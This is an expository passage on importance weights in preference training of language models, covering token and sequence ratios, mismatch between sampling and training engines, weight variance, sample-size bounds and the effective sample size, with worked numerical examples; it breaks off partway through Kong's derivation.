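# Diagnosing Unreliable Importance Weights in Preference Training of Language Models

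## Preference training and the role of importance weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The model writes responses, a second model that imitates human preferences scores them, and an optimizer changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In most training systems, the responses come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, either an earlier version of it or the same version running on other software. An importance weight corrects for this difference. It is the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The correction is exact on average, but in a finite batch a few very large weights can dominate the update. Capping the weights is a common remedy, but it introduces a systematic error.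 Both problems can develop while the training curves that engineers monitor look normal.

### The training loop

RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from a public dataset: asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change, and the annotator preferred the second. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and under the standard Bradley-Terry model the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

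$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,a)-R(x,b))}},$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%.

After that, training repeats one cycle. The model samples several responses to a prompt, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code converts the score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average score of the responses to that prompt. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The update raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the last two. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses this baseline and also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate network to predict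 the baseline at every token.

The direction of the update comes from a short calculation. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The goal is a high expected score $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

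This is the policy gradient. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The subtraction reduces noise, so in practice the advantage $A$ replaces $R$. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as the survey, shows that the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the code only has to add up per-token terms and multiply by the advantage.

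Preference training usually adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, typically the model that training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the policy can exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Importance weights are computed without the reference model, although its probabilities often appear in the same code as the probabilities used for the weights.

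### The importance-sampling identity

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the policy that the optimizer is updating. When another policy $\mu$ wrote the responses, the average has to change with it. For any quantity $f(y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,f(y)\right],$$

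provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce. Suppose only two responses exist. Policy $\mu$ writes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, $\pi_\theta$ writes each half the time, and only the second earns a reward, of 1. The expected reward under $\pi_\theta$ is 0.5. Samples from $\mu$ contain the second response only 20% of the time, but each carries the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and 0.2 × 2.5 is again 0.5.

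The behavior policy $\mu$ is the model, with the engine and settings it ran on, that generated the training responses. The current policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being updated, as the training engine computes its probabilities. For a single token, the token ratio is the current policy's probability of that token divided by the behavior policy's probability of it, given the same preceding text. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the exact importance weight of a response, the sequence weight, is the product of all its token ratios. A three-token response illustrates this with invented numbers:

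| Token | Behavior policy | Current policy | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| will | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| rain | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Whole response | 0.0800 | 0.1296 | 1.62 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 1.62, the same as dividing 0.1296 by 0.08, so the response counts 1.62 times in the gradient. The same calculation works when a model calls tools or browses between its own tokens, because the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, as Li (2025) shows in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, part of the documentation of a widely used open-source training library.

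Most training code multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio instead of the full sequence weight. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, justifies this as a first-order approximation. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, the product is roughly $1+\sum_t\delta_t$. For ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9, the approximation gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.6, while the exact product is 1.62. The approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart, because it leaves out every product of two or more $\delta_t$ terms.

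There is still a theoretical reason to consider the sequence weight. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies a broad class of updates that use another policy's responses. It proves that, without a KL penalty, the best policy is a stationary point of such an update only if the update weights responses in proportion to the sequence weight at that policy, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline. With a KL penalty, a suitable baseline can make the best policy a stationary point without any weights. This matters for preference training, where the penalty is common, but the unweighted update does not match the ordinary policy gradient on the way to that policy. Using the sequence weight recovers that gradient, but with a variance that typically grows exponentially with length.

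### Why the two policies differ

Policy drift is the growing difference between the current policy and the behavior policy. Part of it comes from reusing a batch. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, the training code splits a large batch of responses into smaller ones and updates the parameters after each. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. If sampling and training use identical software, every token ratio equals 1 at the first step. At later steps, the current policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Staleness is the number of parameter updates made since a response was generated.

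Asynchronous sampling adds to the mismatch between the model that generates responses and the model being trained. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and in a system that waits for every response, one slow answer leaves most of the hardware idle. Engineers therefore run sampling and training at the same time on separate processors and copy new parameters to the sampler only at intervals. Some systems update the sampler while it is still generating a response, so the first and last tokens come from different versions of the model.

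Engine mismatch can occur even when the model's parameters have not been updated. Sampling software such as vLLM and training software such as FSDP implement the same network with different numerical routines. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can assign clearly different probabilities to the same token with identical parameters. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0. The operators therefore wrongly believed that their training run was on-policy, meaning that it learned only from the current model's own responses. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to sampling routines whose output depends on which other requests are in the batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few of their sub-networks for each token, a small numerical difference can also cause the two engines to send the same token to different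 sub-networks.

The behavior policy also includes the sampler's settings. If the sampler draws only from the most probable tokens, its distribution differs from the network's raw output, and a ratio computed from the raw output has the wrong denominator. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to return the probabilities it had actually used for sampling.

### Which probability goes in the denominator

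The correct denominator for the importance weight is the behavior policy's probability. Training code often divides by something else, but the result still appears in logs and papers as "the ratio". Three denominators are in use: the sampling engine's probability, the training engine's probability at the sampler's parameters, and the training engine's probability just before the current batch. The choice determines which parts of the drift the ratio includes.

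| Denominator | Engine mismatch | Updates before the current batch | Updates on the current batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling engine | included | included | included |
| Trainer at the sampler's parameters | left out | included | included |
| Trainer before the current batch | left out | left out | included |

The last two coincide in a synchronous system, because the sampler receives the newest parameters before each batch, but they differ under asynchronous sampling. In *Rollout Correction*, the practical guide in the same library's documentation, Li (2025) calls it a common mistake to treat the trainer's older probabilities as the behavior policy's. The library offers two corrections. One uses the sampling engine's probabilities throughout. The other keeps the trainer's probabilities from before the batch as the anchor for PPO's clipping, which removes a sample's gradient once its ratio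 has moved too far. This option also multiplies by a separate weight for the gap between that anchor and the sampler, and it requires an extra pass through the network. The first option avoids that pass, but, as Lambert points out, clipping then acts on a noisier ratio that differs from 1 even before any update.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) show how much the choice of denominator can matter. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while the sampler kept its initial parameters. PPO with the trainer's probabilities from before each batch in the denominator solved none of the test problems at the end, and its KL divergence from on-policy training was 699 times the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. Their method, which divides by the trainer's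 probabilities at the sampler's parameters, ended with a KL divergence of 1.9 times that baseline and solved 31.7% of the problems, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. The gap between the two methods is very large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the denominator because their method also subtracts a correction for engine mismatch.

With the trainer's probability at the sampler's parameters, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the logarithm of the true token ratio splits exactly into two parts:

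$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness part}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{engine part}}.$$

All probabilities here are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the training engine, at the sampler's parameters, gives the word "will" from the example a probability of 0.21 where the sampling engine gave 0.20, the engine part is log(0.21/0.20), about 0.05, and the staleness part is log(0.30/0.21), about 0.36. They sum to log 1.5, about 0.41.

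Li and colleagues measured both parts. With a sampler that stored its parameters at reduced precision, the engine part stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. With a stale sampler, the staleness part grew by two orders of magnitude. When they combined the two conditions, the engine part was the same size as it had been alone. This suggests that the engine part behaves like a fixed offset, while the staleness part is driven by the updates. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that engine mismatch is not a static numerical artifact, and proposes a learning-rate schedule to correct it. Forty steps on small models may be too few to resolve the disagreement.

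The split also requires the response's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which may no longer be available. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that by the time a long response reaches the trainer, the trainer has often discarded the parameters that produced it. Engineers can store old copies of the parameters, run a separate model to compute the missing values, or interrupt sampling before each update, but these all require extra memory, hardware or time. Otherwise they substitute some intermediate policy for $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The two factors still multiply to the correct ratio, but neither measures only staleness or only engine mismatch, so a threshold meant for one acts partly on the other.

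### Silent failure

Reward and loss curves can look normal even when a gradient estimate is unreliable because a few samples dominate it or a cap biases it. For example, if seven of eight responses have a sequence weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 30, the eighth holds 30/37 of the total weight, about 81%, so the update depends mostly on that response. Capping the weights at 2 reduces its share to 2/9 and makes the gradient vary less. But the response then has only one fifteenth of the weight that the importance sampling identity requires, and if similar responses keep hitting the cap, averaging over more batches will not remove the error.

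Either fault may not show in the usual plots. The training reward is the average score of the sampled responses, without importance weights, so it reflects bad updates only after the updated model has generated new responses. The loss is also a poor guide because advantages measured against a group average sum to zero within each group, which keeps the loss near zero whether or not the model is improving. Capping the weights smooths the loss further. "Unreliable" describes the estimate rather than the training outcome, since a run can still succeed despite many bad estimates.

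Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, reported four GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, each with 1,024 responses per step, that learned steadily and then collapsed as the size of the gradient suddenly exploded. Some of the runs were nominally on-policy, and the usual fixes did not help, so the researchers suspected engine mismatch, which they said can "silently kill" training. The reward curves alone do not establish that the importance weights were already unreliable while the runs were still learning steadily, which could only be shown by measuring the weights.

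Most recent measurements of this kind come from mathematics and puzzle tasks that a program can score. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a model to reason with tools, and the Countdown puzzle task gives a reward of +1 or −1. The ratios are calculated the same way in preference training because they don't include the reward, and Lambert notes that the same algorithms work with either a learned reward model or an automatic checker. The reward errors differ, however, because a reward model is a fitted approximation that can go out of date as the policy changes. If it overrates a response, a large weight multiplies the error. The penalty also differs, since many reasoning runs switch off the KL term that preference training usually keeps. Those runs may therefore drift more than a preference run at the same learning rate.

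## Why importance weights become extreme on long responses

The sequence weight on a long response is the product of thousands of token ratios, so it can become extreme even when the difference between the two policies is too small to notice at any single token. The damage depends on how widely the weights spread around their average and on how many responses the batch contains.

### The average and the variance of the weights

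Write $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$ for the sequence weight. Putting $f=1$ into the importance-sampling identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]=\sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=1.$$

The weights therefore average exactly one under the behavior policy, however far the two policies have moved apart. Their spread shows up only in the second moment, the average of the squared weights:

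$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\sum_y\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)^2}{\mu(y|x)}=1+\chi^2(\pi_\theta\|\mu),\qquad \chi^2(\pi_\theta\|\mu)=\sum_y\frac{(\pi_\theta(y|x)-\mu(y|x))^2}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

Expanding the square in the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ gives the second moment, minus 2, plus 1, which proves the equality. Since the weights average one, their variance is also $\chi^2$. In the earlier example, $\mu$ generates the two responses 80% and 20% of the time, and $\pi_\theta$ generates each half the time. The weights are 0.625 and 2.5, their second moment is 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.56, and the chi-square divergence is 0.56. In a very large batch, the ESS fraction approaches one divided by the second moment, which is 0.64 here.

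In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) follow the same steps for language models and relate the weights to the KL divergence, which is the average log weight under the current policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log w]$. The second moment is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the ESS fraction is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. They then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to staleness, and conclude that the value of old responses decays exponentially. However, $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ is only an upper bound, and the true fraction can be far lower on long responses.

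### Finite and infinite variance

When the weighted quantity has a finite variance, the error of its average over $n$ independent samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The errors are also roughly normal, by the central limit theorem, so ordinary error bars work. If the variance is infinite but the mean exists, the average still converges to the right value, but the $1/\sqrt n$ rate no longer holds.

Importance weights can have infinite variance even when both distributions are simple. Suppose the samples come from an exponential distribution with density $3e^{-3x}$ and the target has density $e^{-x}$. The weight is $e^{2x}/3$, which has mean one. Its second moment is the integral of $e^{x}/3$ over all positive $x$, which is infinite. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, simulated a pair of exponential distributions whose rates differ by this factor of three.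 The running average of the weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, because a single draw occasionally outweighed thousands of earlier ones. In simulations with infinite-variance weights, *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) found that the error curves of all the estimators it compared flattened out, including those designed to control large weights.

### How many samples are enough

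Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, asked how large a sample has to be before a weighted average is close to its true value with high probability. Their answer is about $e^L$, where $L=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)$. In the notation used here, let $I_n(f)$ be the average of $w f$ over $n$ responses from the behavior policy and $I(f)$ its true value. If $n=e^{L+t}$ with $t\ge 0$, then

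$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n(f)-I(f)|\le \|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_{\pi_\theta}(\log w> L+t/2)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the current policy. In the other direction, if $n=e^{L-t}$, then for the constant function $f=1$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(I_n(1)\ge 1-\delta\big)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_{\pi_\theta}(\log w\le L-t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

The average weight in a batch estimates $I(1)$, whose true value is 1, but with too few samples it usually falls below 1. This happens because a typical response of the current policy has a weight near $e^L$, so the behavior policy produces it about $e^L$ times less often than the current policy does. A batch much smaller than $e^L$ will probably contain no such response.

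The fluctuation terms, which are the probabilities in the two bounds, become small only when $t$ is large compared with $s$, the spread of $\log w$ around its mean. The theorem therefore puts the required sample size at $e^{L\pm O(s)}$, which is "about $e^L$" on a logarithmic scale.

The result also covers averages that divide by the sum of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an example where such an average fails. Let $f$ be 1 for every response with a log weight of at most $L-t/2$ and 0 for the rest. With only $e^{L-t}$ samples, the estimate equals exactly 1 with probability at least $1-e^{-t/2}$, even if the true value is close to 0. When this happens, the batch contains no response with $f=0$, so the error can't be detected from the batch.

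Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives a stricter requirement from the chi-square divergence. For $f=1$, the mean squared error of the weighted average is exactly $\chi^2/n$, so keeping it below $C$ takes at least $\chi^2/C$ samples. A second argument does not use mean squared error. Putting all the weight on one of $n$ samples is the most uneven weighting possible, and it has a chi-square divergence of $n-1$ from equal weights and a KL divergence of $\log n$. If the two policies are further apart than that, $n$ samples cannot represent the difference. This gives necessary sample sizes of roughly $\chi^2$ and $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. With fewer samples, with probability at least one half, either the total weight is too high or the estimate of a particular test quantity is wrong. That quantity is the weight itself for the chi-square bound and the log weight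 for the KL bound.

Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the variance a poor guide to sample size because it overstates how many samples are needed. In one of their examples, the sampler counts heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the KL divergence and 2.8 million by the variance. Sanz-Alonso agrees that a small mean squared error is sufficient but not necessary, since rare, very large errors can make it infinite even when almost every estimate is good. This is a fair reason to prefer the KL figure for a single estimate. But a training run makes hundreds or thousands of successive updates, so a very large error that occurs in only one batch in a thousand can still affect the run.

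### A worked example

Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normal, with standard deviation 0.03. Most token ratios then lie between 0.97 and 1.03. Each logarithm must have mean −0.00045, which is minus half the variance, for the ratios to average one. Over $T$ tokens, the log weight is normal with mean $-0.00045\,T$ and variance $0.0009\,T$. The second moment of the weight, which is the average of $e^{2\log w}$, is therefore $e^{0.0009T}$, so the ESS fraction for an infinitely large batch is $e^{-0.0009T}$. The KL divergence is $0.00045\,T$.

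| Tokens | Standard deviation of log weight | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Inverse ESS fraction | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.0005 | 1.0009 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 37 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 90 | 8,100 | 0.00012 |

The ESS fraction computed from individual token ratios is 0.999 at every response length, but for 10,000-token responses, the fraction computed from sequence weights is about 8,000 times smaller.

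At 10,000 tokens, the estimated number of samples needed is 90 based on the KL divergence and 8,100 based on the inverse ESS fraction. The distribution of the weights helps explain this gap. Under the behavior policy, the log weight has mean −4.5 and standard deviation 3, so the median weight is about 0.011 and 93% of responses have a weight below 1. Under the current policy, the mean log weight is +4.5, because reweighting a normally distributed log weight by the importance weights raises its mean by its variance, which is 9. Half of the total weight therefore belongs to responses with weights above $e^{4.5}=90$, and the behavior policy generates about one of these in every 740 responses. A batch of 1,024 responses contains 1.4 of them on average, and a quarter of such batches contain none.

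Squaring the weights raises the mean log weight by the variance once more, to 13.5, so half of the second moment comes from responses with weights above 730,000. The behavior policy produces such a response about once in a billion. These rare responses account for the difference between 90 and 8,100. The 90 is the exponential of the average log weight under the current policy, and the 8,100 is the average of the weight itself, which a few enormous values pull up. When the log weights are normally distributed, the second figure is exactly the square of the first.

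Neither 90 nor 8,100 responses is a safe batch size. With 8,100, the average weight still has a standard error of 1, as large as the value it estimates, and reducing that to 0.1 would take 810,000. The figure of 90 comes from the mean log weight of 4.5, but the log weight has a standard deviation of 3, so one standard deviation either way spans 4 to 1,800 samples. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target, divided by the sample size, tends to zero. When the fluctuations in the log weight have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, the logarithm of the sample size must exceed the KL divergence by a margin that grows faster than the fluctuations. The weights in a batch are expected to add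 up to the batch size, so a single response with a weight above the batch size exceeds that expected total. In the example, half of the current policy's responses have a weight above 90, and 7% have one above 8,100.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

Token ratios within a response are not independent, but given the preceding text, the next token's ratio always averages one under the behavior policy. High ratios therefore cannot make later ratios high on average. However, ratios in the same response can be similarly far from one. They are farther from one throughout a response full of uncertain steps than in a response that copies out a formula.

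Differences in variance between responses can greatly increase the second moment of the weights, even when the average variance stays the same. Suppose the token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02 in half of the responses and 0.0374 in the other half, which leaves the average variance at 0.0009. At 10,000 tokens, the second moment is the average of $e^4$ and $e^{14}$, or about 600,000, compared with 8,100 when every response has the same variance. Nearly all of the 600,000 comes from the half with the larger standard deviation.

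The log ratios are also not normally distributed. In Countdown runs with a stale sampler, Li and colleagues found that the 1% of tokens with the largest staleness part accounted for 78% of the sum of that part over all tokens at step 5, and 11% at step 40. On Qwen3-1.7B, the token-level ESS fraction fell below one half at step 11, while a normal distribution with the measured mean predicted step 14. The normal model was therefore too optimistic even for single tokens, whose weights don't involve multiplying ratios across a response.

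The same experiments show that an extreme weight does not always mean training has failed. With a sampler that used reduced-precision parameters, the engine part of the log weight reached 8.9 on long responses, a factor of about 7,300 in the sequence weight. Yet after a correction that subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position, the bias of the update stayed within the gradient noise. Extreme sequence weights ruin an estimator that uses them, but a token-level update can still work because it never multiplies the token weights together, though this makes it biased.

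Extra length makes the weights more extreme only if the two policies disagree on the added tokens. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the concentration of weight on a few samples practically guaranteed as the number of dimensions rises, and a response of 10,000 tokens has very many dimensions. Sanz-Alonso objects that this rests entirely on the tendency of distributions to differ more in higher-dimensional spaces, which they need not do. In the example, the exponent is the variance per token multiplied by the length, so a thousand tokens on which the two policies agree perfectly add nothing to it.

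### Bounded weights that behave as if they were unbounded

Mathematically, the variance of the importance weights cannot be infinite here, provided that the sampler does not exclude tokens that the current policy can produce. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, and training code limits the length of a response. There are therefore finitely many possible responses, each with a finite weight, so the weights have a maximum.

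The bound has no practical use, however. If no token ratio ever exceeds 1.1, the largest possible weight of a 10,000-token response is $1.1^{10{,}000}$, a number with 414 digits. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is useful only once a batch is large enough to include the weights that dominate the variance, and a batch of a thousand responses is far too small for that. With smaller batches, the average behaves as it would under a heavy tail, so it is too low in most batches and far too high in a few.

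In *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) studied this regime when approximating one probability distribution with a simpler one. They drew weights from Pareto-type distributions and compared the sample mean with the true mean. When the tail shape $k$ was above 0.7, the sample mean was far below the true mean even with a million draws. Although the estimator is unbiased, almost every estimate a user would see is too small. They expect the same problem when the weights are bounded by a very large constant. In their correlated normal distributions, the ratios stayed bounded, but as the dimension rose, the regions where the two distributions place most of their samples overlapped less and less. The software guide *pareto diagnostics*, written for the R package posterior, accordingly recommends checking the tail even where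 theory guarantees a finite variance.

Sanz-Alonso's tables contain an apparently accidental example of this. One of them shifts a standard normal distribution by $m$, which gives normal log weights with mean $-m^2/2$ and standard deviation $m$. At $m=3$ the weights have the same distribution as those of the 10,000-token responses above, and all their moments are finite. He estimated the chi-square divergence from $10^8$ random draws and reports necessary sample sizes of roughly $10^3$ at $m=3$ and $10^4$ at $m=3.5$. The exact divergence is $e^{m^2}-1$, with which his formula gives about 6,700 and 173,000. His estimates are too low probably because the draws seldom reached the values that make up most of the second moment.

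The objection does rule out inferring from a batch that the true variance is infinite, and a fitted tail describes only the range of weights observed in that batch. But that range is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust the next update.

### Which tokens produce the extremes

A token that the behavior policy sampled with probability $q$ has a ratio of at most $1/q$, because the current policy's probability cannot exceed 1. Very large ratios can therefore come only from tokens to which the behavior policy assigned low probability.

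For engine mismatch, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a more precise statement in *Taming the Tail*. A network computes a score, called a logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. They assume that the sampling engine's logits differ from the training engine's by at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Raising a token's own logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is its probability, and raising the other logits can lower it by at most as much again. Hence

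$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}\right|\le 2\,\varepsilon_{\max}\,(1-p).$$

The proof evaluates $p$ at a point between the two engines' logits. If $p$ is instead the training engine's probability, the bound holds only approximately, and only when the logits differ slightly. With $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.1$, a token of probability 0.99 can contribute at most 0.002 to the log weight, while a token of probability 0.01 can contribute almost 0.2.

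The errors on sampled tokens are also biased in one direction. If rounding raises a rare token's logit in the sampler, the sampler picks that token more often, so the rare tokens in the data tend to have a higher probability under the sampler than under the trainer, which puts their ratios below 1. Over a long response these small shortfalls compound, and the typical sequence weight falls toward zero. In the worked example, the median was 0.011. Since the average has to remain 1, a few responses must have very large weights.

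Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the bound by an exact identity in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two engines' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for the sampled token. Then

$$\text{token ratio}-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the ratio is 2.55 at $p=0.1$, 1.17 at $p=0.9$ and 1.002 at $p=0.999$. In measurements of about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by less than a factor of two across confidence levels. But the median absolute deviation of the log ratio was 0.115 for tokens with a probability below 0.5 and 0.00001 for those above 0.999. About 42% of the tokens had a probability above 0.99 and contributed almost nothing to the typical spread.

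The assumption of small, bounded errors suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models. The largest $|\varepsilon|$ was 19.4 in the mixture-of-experts model and 2.1 in a dense model of the same family. Part of the difference comes from the two engines choosing different sub-networks. Where the engines agreed on the sub-networks in every layer, 4.5% of logit differences exceeded 0.5, compared with 18.5% where they disagreed in seven or more layers. Even with full agreement at the current token, the spread was three times that of the dense model, possibly because of disagreements earlier in the text.

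In 510,915 tokens scored with a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning, those with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios. From the reported figures, the second moment of a single token's ratio is between 23 and 24, compared with 1.0009 in the worked example. Ratios above 1 can dominate the variance even though ratios below 1 are more common, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no comparable upper limit.

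Ratios far below 1 cause a different problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces collapsing responses to a few tokens, or even one, with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer. The other tokens in those responses differed by about 0.001. An exact weight would cut such a response's influence to a fortieth or less, while an unweighted update trains on the full response, including everything the model wrote after the faulty token. Averages hide these cases. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability per batch was small, but the maximum could reach 1.0.

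*Taming the Tail* proposes excluding the least probable tokens from training. At each step, both engines drop every token whose probability is less than $e^{-13}$, about two millionths, of the most probable token's, and rescale the remaining probabilities. On Qwen3-14B-Base, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, the uncorrected run collapsed early, while the pruned run kept a stable gap between the engines and scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Pruning combined with masking beat the uncorrected run's best score by 26.55%. Pruning changes the training objective by at most the maximum reward times the response length times the largest probability mass dropped at any step. At 16,384 tokens, keeping this bound below 1% of the maximum reward requires dropping less than 0.6 millionths of the probability mass at every step, which the threshold does not guarantee for a vocabulary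 of more than 100,000 tokens. The experiment therefore supports the method more than the bound does, but it covers only one model and one test.

The same identity applies to policy drift because it holds for any two sets of logits. But here the training updates produce the difference in log-odds, so rounding does not limit its size. If recent updates have raised the probability of a rare token, its ratio can be large without any numerical error, and its weight then correctly measures how much the policy has changed.

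## Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) of a weighted batch estimates how many responses from the current policy would give an equally accurate average. The usual formula needs only the importance weights:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Dividing the ESS by the number of responses gives the ESS fraction, which is exactly 1 for on-policy data. *PipelineRL* (2025), a paper on asynchronous training, describes the ESS as a common measure of importance sampling quality in reinforcement learning. The formula relies on several approximations, and the least safe concern rare large weights and gradients of unequal size.

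### Kong's derivation

The statistician Kong sketched the derivation in a 1992 technical report but left out the final steps. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, completed it and listed its assumptions. It starts from the self-normalized average, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of responses:

$$\tilde I=\frac{\sum_i w_i f(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

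Let $I$ be the true mean of $f$ under the current policy $\pi$. A plain average of $n$ responses from $\pi$ has variance $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f)/n$. Kong defined the ESS as $n$ times the ratio of this variance to the variance of the weighted average $\tilde I$. If the weighted average has four times the variance of the plain one, $n$ weighted responses give the same variance as $n/4$ responses from $\pi$.

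This definition ignores bias. The self-normalized average is biased because it is a ratio of two random sums. The squared bias shrinks like $1/n^2$ and the variance like $1/n$, so the bias hardly matters in large batches, but in small ones it can make the estimate much less accurate than you would expect from the ESS.

The variance of a ratio rarely has a closed form, so Kong used the delta method, which replaces the ratio by a linear approximation. The error of the average is $\sum_i w_i(f(y_i)-I)/\sum_i w_i$. Replacing the denominator by its expected value, $n$, gives

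$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde I)\approx\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2(f-I)^2\big]=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w\,(f-I)^2\big].$$

The last expectation is that of a product, which splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w\,(f-I)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f)+\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(w,(f-I)^2\big).$$

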